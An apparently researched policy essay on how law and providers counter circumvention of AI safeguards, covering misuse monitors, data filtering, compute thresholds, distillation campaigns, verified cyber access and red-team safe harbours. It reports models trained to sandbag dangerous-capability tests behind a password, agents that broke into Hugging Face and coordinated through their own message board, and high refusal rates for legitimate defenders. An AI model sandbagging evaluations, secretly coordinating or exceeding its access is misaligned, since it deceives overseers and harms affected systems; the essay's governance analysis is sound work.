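Even a perfect stateful monitor would have to keep records on people who have done nothing wrong. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* describes a monitor as a surveillance mechanism. Monitors that work across accounts extend this surveillance, because one person's suspicious request can lead a model to read a stranger's conversation that was grouped in the same cluster.

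Providers already keep some of this material. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI stores API prompts and responses for 30 days by default to monitor abuse, and customers need approval to have nothing stored. Google's Vertex AI service keeps prompts for 90 days when a classifier flags suspicious activity. Thirty days is far longer than the one business day over which a bank must add up cash deposits, but it is too short to connect a payroll total requested in early March with one requested in late April.

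*Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a paper on detecting risks of psychological harm in chatbot conversations, suggests ways to limit the intrusion on users' privacy. Its detector measures only the AI's responses, and the paper recommends testing it on synthetic or external data so that staff don't have to routinely read users' conversations. It also recommends encrypting the results, restricting access and deleting them when no longer needed.

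Encryption and early deletion would also suit a misuse monitor, although early deletion shortens its memory. Judging the agent's actions comes close to measuring only responses. But the paper also advises against using detections to judge individual users, which a monitor does when it blocks accounts. A buffer that keeps only 30 requests per user stores much less than a full history. Those 30 are also the ones that look worst out of context, so a leak or a careless reviewer could do particular harm to an innocent user.

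## Rules on training procedures

Unlike a stateful monitor, a training rule doesn't require the provider to keep records of its users, because it applies before anyone has sent a prompt. Some training rules control the data a model learns from, and some require the developer to train the model to behave safely. Others attach legal duties to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.

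Rules on data offer the strongest protection against reworded prompts. If a model never learned a fact and cannot work it out, no prompt can extract it. Safety training, such as OpenAI's safe completion, changes the model itself, so it still works when someone downloads the model and runs it where no provider can check prompts or answers, though later fine-tuning can weaken it. A rule on computing power can bring a model to a regulator's attention during training, when there are no answers to inspect, but it does not make the model safer by itself.

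The EU's AI Act mainly uses the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models face stricter rules. Its specific rules on data require developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law and to publish a summary of their training material. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, but they can choose how. They could, for example, filter the training data.

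### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the data

To test a data rule, researchers train similar models on filtered and unfiltered text and compare their performance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with 6.9-billion-parameter models. They used a list of terms to find documents that might concern biological threats and a classifier to select which ones to remove. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on tests of the subject and as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They also resisted further training on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand.

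That resistance matters most for models that anyone can download, since their developers have no other lasting control over them. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt or came from a search tool. A rule on training data therefore gives less protection when a model can search the web.

Anthropic's *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025) reports a smaller effect. Filtering lowered a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%, reducing its margin above the 25% expected from guessing by a third. Because the model's accuracy was so low even without filtering, this result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a much more capable model.

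In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford tried removing individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. If a history of a hospital contains two sentences of pharmacology, a document filter must keep or discard the whole history, while a token filter can hide just those two sentences. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering harmed the models' abilities in neighbouring subjects less. It also worked better on larger models. The largest filtered models handled medical text about as well as unfiltered models trained with a 7,000th of the computing power.

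All these models were far smaller than commercial ones, and a larger model may be able to work out a missing fact from general science that no filter would remove. Filtering also affects every user of the model. A provider can switch off a classifier for a vetted vaccine researcher, but if the model never learned what she needs, the provider would have to supply the documents or train a second model.

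### Thresholds in Europe, California and New York

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the law regulates general-purpose AI models by their capabilities. Capabilities are hard to measure before a model exists, so the Act uses computing power as a proxy. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as a multiplication. For many large language models, a simple formula gives the approximate total:

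$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

*P* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the Act's main threshold.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Position in December 2026 |
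|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | Technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, models with "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ FLOP | Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports, cybersecurity | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports, plus a published safety framework if the developer and its affiliates have revenue above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
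| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework, incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

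An amending regulation came into force in July 2026 and postponed many parts of the EU AI Act. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. None of the eleven changes in the summary *Digital Omnibus on AI* concerns the 10²⁵ threshold. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that the threshold dates from 2023 and that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

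The European threshold is a rule backed by a standard. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it falls short of the most advanced models, but the safeguards the developer has added do not count in its favour. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The threshold therefore determines only whether the developer or the Commission has to act first. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training starts.

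### What counts towards the total

A threshold on training gives developers a reason to train in stages, just as the $10,000 cash report gives people a reason to split their deposits. Europe and California both respond by counting the stages together. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a developer does to a model after the start of the main training run as part of the same model. California adds the original run to any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. These rules cover the model's whole development, whereas a bank adds up the cash from one business day.

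The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. They also explain how to count less obvious uses of computing power:

| Computing power used to | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Generate private synthetic data (training text written by a model), including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Train other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
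| Train a larger model whose answers this one learns from | No |
| Test the model, or run failed experiments that only teach the staff something | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count all 100. Otherwise it could leave most of the work out of the total.

Merging a model into a new one can add far more to the new model's compute count than training on the old model's answers. Suppose a company has a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the company merges that model's parameters into a new one, the new model starts far above the threshold of 10²⁵. If the old model instead generates private training examples, using 10²⁴ FLOP, and a smaller model trains on them with 4 × 10²⁴, the total is 5 × 10²⁴, or half the threshold. The smaller model may still have inherited much of the larger one's ability.

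California's definition does not mention synthetic data or merged models, so a developer could dispute whether either is part of the training run or a "material modification".

A different test applies when one company modifies another's model. Under the European guidelines, the second company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵. The duties then cover only the modification, although for a model with systemic risk they include assessing and reducing the risk. The European Commission accepts that few modifications are currently so large. In California, a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model also appears not to be covered, because the law applies to developers who themselves use enough computing power to reach its threshold.

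The European guidelines contain no instruction to combine the compute used in successive modifications by unrelated companies. If two such companies each add 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to that model, one after the other, neither exceeds one third of its original training compute, though together they add half. The one-third threshold is only indicative, however. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or risk, so the Commission could still treat either company as a provider.

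Compute estimates are also less exact than the thresholds. The guidelines accept an estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%, so a company could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10²⁵. Unreported training runs are a harder problem for regulators. The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research service, discusses the difficulty of verifying both declared and undeclared runs.

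### Complying with the letter of the AI Act

Staying just below a threshold is one of many ways to satisfy the Act's wording while defeating its purpose. Yew and colleagues sort these strategies into three tiers, according to whether a company tries to escape the law's scope, qualify for an exemption or be placed in a less strictly regulated category. They found little documented avoidance of the Act in 2025, so most of the strategies they describe are hypotheses, supported by examples from other laws.

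Suppose a system outside the EU ranks job applicants for a German employer. Staff in the same country as the system read the ranking and send the employer a shortlist in their own names. The EU AI Act applies to foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, but the company running the system can argue that the employer is using a human decision. If the staff approve whatever the system suggests, the applicants face the same risks as if the employer had used the ranking directly. An explanatory recital partly addresses this by covering output *intended* for use in the EU. Companies have made similar arguments about location. Google told an American court that an Illinois privacy law did not apply because the relevant processing took place on remote servers, but the court declined to dismiss the case.

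The EU AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties. A company could publish a model as "open source" but require large businesses to buy a separate licence, which would keep its main competitors from using it. Companies already engage in such practices, which critics call "open-washing", but their use to escape the Act is a prediction. The Commission's guidelines, issued a month after the paper appeared, deny the exemption to models whose licences have user limits or separate commercial terms. The guidelines do not clearly exclude another version that the paper suggests, a freely licensed model that is too expensive for most companies to run. Yew and colleagues cite an observed parallel in Japan, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research.

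A small model trained on a larger one's answers is still a general-purpose model but avoids the systemic-risk category. Developers often train small models this way for commercial reasons, but doing it to avoid the threshold is hypothetical. A developer might also train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers have shown that this is possible with versions of GPT-4 and Claude, but that is not evidence that any company has done it to mislead a regulator. Designing a product to fit a category has been observed in the car industry, where Chrysler designed a small vehicle so that American environmental rules would class it as a light truck.

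The paper adds that exploiting a loophole sometimes produces useful innovation. A small model that does the work of a large one is cheaper and uses less electricity, whatever its developer's motives, so a regulator who discouraged every such model would lose those benefits.

### Learning from another company's answers

Training one model on another's answers is called *distillation*. The larger model is the teacher and the smaller one is the student. Companies routinely distill their own models. But a competitor that collects the answers without permission can use distillation to get around the teacher's training rules, because the student can acquire much of the teacher's ability without the safety training or most of the cost.

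In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look unusual for a business customer. Many of the prompts were also harmless on their own, such as requests for careful data analysis. The pattern became visible only across accounts, so detecting it is subject to the same limits on linking accounts as detecting any other split task.

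Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, information from other companies. Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The company's September report describes further campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five:

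| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, roughly twelve times the February figure. The two disclosures cover different companies and periods, so the increase does not show how fast distillation is growing. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. The other two companies, SenseTime and MiniMax, relied partly on intermediaries. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax ran a reselling service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it.

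Moonshot is also said to have forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, presented Claude's replies as its own model's, and kept some of the exchanges for training. Such requests would be especially hard to recognise because they were genuine questions from real people.

All of these claims come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Anthropic has also long supported restricting chip exports to China, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for doing so. Its counts measure how much the companies asked, but not how much their models gained from the answers.

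Blocking dangerous answers does not fully prevent distillation from passing on dangerous abilities. In Anthropic's experiments, distillation helped a student model towards dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over from one field to another. Output safeguards can still make distillation harder. Zhipu tried to collect cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable and gave up after the model's safeguards reduced the quality of what it received. It then turned to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, whose protections its staff thought were weaker. Anthropic now also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes the transcripts less useful for training.

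Compute thresholds can also miss distilled models, since the European total excludes the compute used to train the teacher. The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 addressed distillation directly by treating a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million. Amendments later brought the law closer to California's. Such a clause formally closes the gap, but a regulator would still have to prove which model's answers the student had learned from.

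### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that features of the developer should trigger the law, so that nobody has to decide what counts as one model. They suggest, for example, covering any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. The duties could range from publishing safety information to the kind of intensive supervision nuclear plants receive.

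Their main evidence against compute thresholds is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. Much of o1's improvement came from the time it spent reasoning before each answer, and a threshold on training does not count computing power used at that stage. Also in September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A smaller version of o1, o1-mini, was almost certainly below that threshold, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming.

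Some risks also don't come from any single model. A company might let a competitor steal a valuable training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff, or run hundreds of small models together on a task that none could do alone. A legal duty on the company can cover all of these. It could require the company to report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it has found in any model. A law that applied only after a developer found such abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them.

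Banking law is a precedent, since many duties depend on a bank's size and not on each product it sells. As at a bank, a failure in an AI company's internal procedures can suddenly make an existing product dangerous.

A company could avoid a $1 billion spending trigger by dividing its spending among three sister companies that each spend $400 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that a sham division would be easy to spot. But their sample wording refers to a single "individual or entity", so it would need a clause on affiliates like the one in California's revenue test. MiniMax's alleged shell company suggests that ownership is not always easy to trace, although hiding a reselling business is much simpler than hiding a billion-dollar research programme.

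Which developers face the heavier duties also depends on the financial measure used. A start-up with billions in funding but no product yet would be exempt under California's revenue test but subject to those duties under a spending test.

A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies too small to meet such a trigger. Distillation makes this more likely by letting a follower get some of a leader's results for a fraction of the price. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for systems behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules because the newest risks are likely to appear there first. They see a law with a compute trigger and company-wide duties as a sensible intermediate step. California's SB 53, passed a few months later, combines the two in much the same way.

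In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht supports entity-based rules for a broader reason. He argues that when laws target one harm at a time, nobody has the job of weighing that harm against the benefits of the same dual-use ability, so each interest group asks for its own restriction. He would therefore regulate the inputs to AI (computing power, data and the developers themselves) and accept that some preventable scams and other crimes will still happen.

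That concedes more than necessary. A law that applies to a company can still require it to check answers and monitor accounts, while letting the company choose the methods and change them as attackers adapt. Regulators would then have to judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate. They would need the same evidence about missed attacks and wrongly refused users that any rule on prompts or answers requires.

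## Rules on identity and on circumvention itself

A company that chooses its own safeguards can base them on more than what people ask and what the model answers. Under an *identity rule*, what users may receive depends on evidence of who they are. A *circumvention rule* forbids getting past a safeguard, whatever the person obtains. The payroll company could adopt both by letting the payroll clerk see individual salaries once she logs in and disciplining anyone who combines team totals to find out what a colleague earns.

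### Matching the user to the answer

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes judging users by evidence that is harder to fake than the wording of a prompt, such as confirmation from an employer. The system would work in four steps:

1. The provider defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes the credentials each one requires.
2. Users who need a restricted category get verified in advance. For institutional verification, an outside company checks the user's work email address and asks an authorised person at the institution to confirm the affiliation.
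3. When the model answers a question, a classifier decides whether the answer belongs to a restricted category.
4. The system releases a restricted answer only if the user's credentials match its category. Otherwise it stops the answer and explains which credentials are missing.

Most answers would need no credentials, and the system would refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

Wybitul's example is a question about which parts of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. Vaccine researchers need to know this, and so might someone who wants a virus to escape immunity. Suppose Lena, whose research institute has confirmed her position, asks the question. The classifier labels the answer as advanced virology, which her credentials cover, so she gets the full answer and the system logs the exchange. Max, who has no credentials, sends the same question, word for word. The classifier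 applies the same label, but the system blocks the answer and directs him to get verified. If the classification is uncertain, Max gets his answer, but the system keeps a fuller log for later review.

Credentials help because they separate people who send identical prompts. In the earlier example, 990 honest users and 10 attackers send the same prompt. If 700 of the honest users and only one of the attackers have the right credentials, answering only verified users stops 90% of the attackers and 29% of the honest users. The 290 honest users it stops all lack the backing of a recognised institution.

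Wybitul argues that the system would also prevent unverified users from splitting a forbidden task into parts. This would work only if some necessary part falls into a restricted category, and payroll totals and ordinary programming would not. A provider could restrict more categories, but then more people would need credentials for everyday work.

The proposal would build the classifier into the model. During training, only text from a restricted category would adjust a small module, and a gate would learn to switch that module on whenever a task required that knowledge. The gate would also trigger the credential check, so there would be no separate, less capable monitor for an attacker to exploit. Wybitul reports no experiment, and researchers have shown promising results with the underlying training method only in smaller models.

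### Verified access in late 2026

AI companies already run similar schemes, mainly for cybersecurity. Anthropic's generally available models block most cyber work because the same abilities help both attackers and defenders, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models.

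In April 2026, only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic later extended that programme to 150 more organisations. In October it expanded a separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, from one tier of access to three. OpenAI's scheme, Daybreak, has two tiers.

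| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and the development of exploits (working attacks on a flaw) |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
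| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Specialised cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |

Higher tiers of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* require more evidence. An individual needs government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without recognised accreditation that wants Red Team Access must have been registered for at least a year, employ two testers with offensive security certificates, and supply a recent redacted report, contract or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. It reviews applications for the top tier with the US government.

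OpenAI requires individuals who use Daybreak Blue to be adults with a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Individuals cannot apply for Red. OpenAI reduces refusals on its newest general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, only for Red users, so individuals keep the standard safeguards on that model.

The most capable models have further limits. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of Red customers in November. Researchers had used it to develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers. Of those vulnerabilities, 588 were previously unknown. Through a programme called Fairwind, Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails.

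There is less public detail about biology. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, for vetted developers and US government partners working on biodefence and public health. Anthropic's cyber approval leaves its biology safeguards in place, so a hospital security team with that approval gains no extra access to virology. This fits Wybitul's principle of granting access one category at a time.

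### How much verification unlocks

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied when it sent them requests for advanced work, such as chaining several exploits together.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
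| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model has also learned to refuse the kinds of requests they block. A credential does not change the model's training, which is why OpenAI had to train another model for the users it trusts most. The test covers only the riskiest requests, so it understates how much Blue helps with routine defensive work.

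The figures measure what users gain after approval, but not whether the right people get approved. The two companies' published rules do not include the numbers of rejected applicants, attackers who passed the checks, or approved users who later lost access. Without these numbers, outsiders cannot compare vetting's error rate with a classifier's.

Vetting a user also does not make the model trustworthy. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Axios, two employees said the agents had left one another notes about vulnerabilities on a message board they created. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but accepts that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from their own misbehaviour as well as from misuse. It advises approved users to keep such agents away from the open internet and production systems.

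### When a government decides who qualifies

In June 2026 the US government imposed its own identity rules. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, describes a directive that barred foreign nationals from two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for all users. Two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5.

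OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, but argued that this process should not become the long-term default. Nationality is easy to define but a poor guide to a user's purpose, since a rule based on it excludes a foreign hospital's security team and admits a domestic criminal.

### Bans in providers' terms

Providers' terms usually forbid users to defeat safeguards. OpenAI's terms of use forbid bypassing its protective measures, with no mention of purpose. Anthropic's usage policy is narrower and forbids bypassing guardrails to obtain harmful outputs without the company's permission. It also forbids using several accounts to avoid detection, or a new account to get around a ban. Google prohibits circumventing safety filters but says it may make exceptions for educational or scientific purposes.

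A ban on circumvention that has no purpose test can catch people whom a safeguard has wrongly stopped. Suppose a student asks how to secure a server, is refused because her question contains terms that attackers use, and rewords it. Read literally, such a ban covers her rewording, while a ban tied to harmful outputs does not. The structuring offence has the same weakness as the literal ban, because it can catch people whose cash is lawful.

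Verified users accept further conditions. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy forbids Daybreak users from doing dual-use work maliciously, without permission, or beyond the permission they have. Permission is easier to check than malice, because a tester can produce a contract listing the systems the owner agreed to let her attack. OpenAI also bans reselling access, which would let strangers use an approved customer's credentials.

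Under a ban on circumvention, the provider still has to notice the two payroll totals and connect them, and the usual penalty is the loss of an account, which a determined attacker can replace. But the ban lets the provider act on clear evidence of evasion, such as 50 coordinated accounts, without first proving that anyone obtained a dangerous answer.

### Section 1201 and the locked work

US copyright law has an older circumvention rule. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids circumventing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film. It separately forbids supplying tools designed for that purpose. Courts can award between $200 and $2,500 in statutory damages for each act, and a wilful violation for profit is a crime.

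Courts disagree about whether liability for circumvention requires a connection to copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage door openers sued a company whose remote control worked with its doors. The Federal Circuit required a reasonable connection between the access and copyright infringement, and it rejected the claim because owners were entitled to use the software in the openers they had bought. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit required no such connection. It held a company liable for selling a bot that evaded detection software in the game World of Warcraft, although players who used the bot did not infringe copyright.

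The Ninth Circuit reads section 1201 as punishing circumvention whatever the person does afterwards, so the exceptions matter. Some are permanent, including limited ones for encryption research and security testing. On the advice of the head of the Copyright Office, the Librarian of Congress also grants temporary exemptions every three years to people whom the ban prevents from making lawful uses of a work. Applicants must produce evidence of the harm. These exemptions can cover circumvention but not the supply of tools for it.

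One temporary exemption covers good-faith security research on a device the researcher lawfully acquired, or on a computer system whose owner or operator has given permission. A researcher can therefore examine software on her own phone, but she needs a company's consent to examine a chatbot running on its servers.

Researchers asked for a broader exemption from section 1201 in the round that ended in October 2024, so that they could test generative AI for bias and other harmful behaviour. The Copyright Office recommended against it, and the Librarian agreed. The Office found that the researchers' obstacles, such as suspended accounts, came mostly from companies' control over their own platforms, and that an exemption would not remove them. It acknowledged the value of the research and suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

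That was a mixed result for researchers. The reasoning suggests that rewording a prompt does not ordinarily violate section 1201, but it does not bind a court, and it would not extend to someone who breaks the encryption on a stolen model. The law is also poorly suited to many AI safeguards. Dana's salary, for example, is a fact, which copyright does not protect, so an employee who works it out has not unlocked a copyrighted work. The current exemptions last until October 2027.

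### Excluded users and lost privacy

Identity rules are more likely to wrongly refuse people with little paperwork than people whose requests look suspicious. A skilled tester who works alone cannot get Anthropic's Red Team Access, and a new firm without an accreditation may have to wait a year. Companies have responded partly with money. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits, and its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* form is open to nonprofits and maintainers of open-source software who want subsidised access. But according to the form, applying does not guarantee access to a model, so the subsidy helps people who lack funds more than those who lack credentials.

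Another response is to give people the benefit of a powerful model without giving them access to it. Anthropic scans open-source projects for free with its strongest models (Anthropic 2026), so a volunteer maintainer can learn about flaws in her code without qualifying to use an exploit-writing model herself. This works for services with a defined result, but less well for open-ended research.

Approved users give up some privacy. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as trading closer monitoring for fewer filters. Anthropic requires data retention by default and has people review automated safety flags. Security teams may be sending details of unrepaired flaws, so a leak could help the attackers the programme is meant to stop. Some organisations are exempt from retention, and Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they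 control.

### Borrowed and bought identities

The more an approved account can do, the more it is worth to someone who could not get one. The account networks behind the distillation campaigns show that people will buy access in bulk, although ordinary accounts are much easier to obtain than vetted ones.

Physical security keys make it hard to take over an account with a stolen password, but they do little to stop an approved employee from running requests for a friend. For its higher tiers, Anthropic therefore also requires background checks and devices the organisation controls, and it limits seats to the named team. If an organisation exceeds its seat limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it complies.

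Companies that serve clients create a similar problem without any dishonesty. If a security firm put an unrestricted model inside a product, Anthropic would know the firm but not who was asking the questions. Anthropic allows a managed service, with separate approval, if the firm's own staff operate the model and customers see only reviewed results. It does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly.

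Credentials that tie each account to one person would make it easier to monitor people who use several accounts, but they would not reveal when two verified people pool their answers.

### Safe harbours for testers

A ban on circumvention can deter people who would find and report a safeguard's weaknesses. To test a filter, a researcher has to try to get past it, and if she succeeds, she may lose the account she needs for the rest of her work. The ban is less likely to deter attackers, because they already plan to break the rules.

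Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). A *legal safe harbour* is a company's promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. A *technical safe harbour* protects researchers' accounts from suspension, for example by letting universities or other independent bodies vet them, with a right of appeal. The technical safe harbour addresses the problem the Copyright Office identified, because a promise not to sue does not restore a researcher's access after the company closes their account.

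Attackers would call themselves researchers, so a company can judge people by their conduct: whether they registered the test, stopped once the weakness was clear, reported it privately and kept dangerous output from spreading. Relying on registration alone would again exclude people without institutions, so an appeal based on conduct matters most to independent researchers.

In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main US computer-crime statute. Companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts, and the policy concerns security flaws, so a study of a chatbot's political bias may fall outside it.

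Testing by invitation avoids the legal risk but lets the company choose who tests its models. Even a government tester has depended on a company's consent. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported in September that Britain's AI Security Institute would not receive the two companies' new models for testing. By December the institute had published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, so access had at least partly resumed.

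### Sharing warnings between providers

A person banned by one provider can apply to another the same day. Providers can make this harder by warning each other, and Anthropic has said that information from other companies helped it trace some of the distillation campaigns. Sharing information would also help with cases like the biology platform that split its requests between two companies' models.

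Sharing bans between providers would also spread mistakes. Suppose three providers each wrongly ban 0.1% of honest users, and their errors are independent. Almost nobody would lose access to all three if each provider kept its own list, but about 0.3% of honest users, or 3,000 in every million, would if each automatically adopted the others' bans. It is safer for providers to share the evidence, such as a payment card used by dozens of banned accounts, and make their own decisions.

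Even that requires sending information about customers to a competitor. Banks have legal protection for this under section 314(b). A similar protection for AI companies could cover a short list of serious harms and give users a way to correct a false report. Otherwise, a researcher whose test one company misread could be refused by every other provider.

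## Which anti-avoidance tests carry over to AI

A company that bans its staff from combining payroll totals still has to work out who has done it. Tax and banking law offer six tests that might help. Yew and colleagues cite the security writer Bruce Schneier, who compares loopholes in legal codes to vulnerabilities in computer code and describes tax lawyers and accountants as "black-hat" hackers. They write about companies and the EU AI Act, so applying legal tests to people who question a chatbot goes further than they do. The tests come from statutes and court cases, but applying them to the payroll chatbot below is an analogy without legal authority.

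### Six tests on two payroll totals

The employee's two totals, $800,000 with Dana and $710,000 without her, show that she earns $90,000.

| Test | Question it asks here | Evidence in court | Evidence the provider has | Can the provider run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End result | Did the employee plan both questions in order to learn Dana's pay? | Planning documents, emails, testimony | Both exchanges and their times | Only if it drops the question of intent |
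| Mutual interdependence | Would the first total have been pointless without the second? | Contracts, the commercial use of each step | How often other people ask for similar totals | Roughly |
| Binding commitment | Did the first question oblige the employee to ask the second? | A contract | Nothing comparable | No |
| Substantial purpose | Did the employee have a substantial reason apart from learning Dana's pay? | Testimony, business records, admissions | A stated reason, perhaps a job title | Only with evidence from outside the chat |
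| Same-person aggregation | Do one person's totals together reveal a salary? | Bank records, identity checks | Login records | Yes, for a single login |
| Offence of splitting | Did the employee split the question to get round the ban? | Testimony, proof that the defendant knew of the reporting rule | Earlier refusals, signs of coordination | Afterwards, with a human reviewer |

The Tenth Circuit's *True v. United States* (1999) shows what the end result test is for. A family with oil and ranching businesses bought five ranches by the same roundabout route. One of its oil companies bought the land and swapped it for oil and gas leases owned by a second family company. The second company passed the land to its partners, who contributed it to the family's ranching partnership. Owners could write off the cost of leases but not land, so this route produced a deduction that a direct purchase would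 not have. The IRS taxed the family as if the ranching partnership had bought the land itself. The Tax Adviser's *Step Transaction Doctrine* quotes the U.S. Tax Court describing such taxpayers as going from point A to point D with unnecessary stops at B and C.

In the payroll case, Dana's salary is point D. The chatbot can check by subtraction whether the employee has enough information to work out that salary, but it can't tell when the employee decided to do so. Someone who asks for one total as part of their job may think of asking for the second only later.

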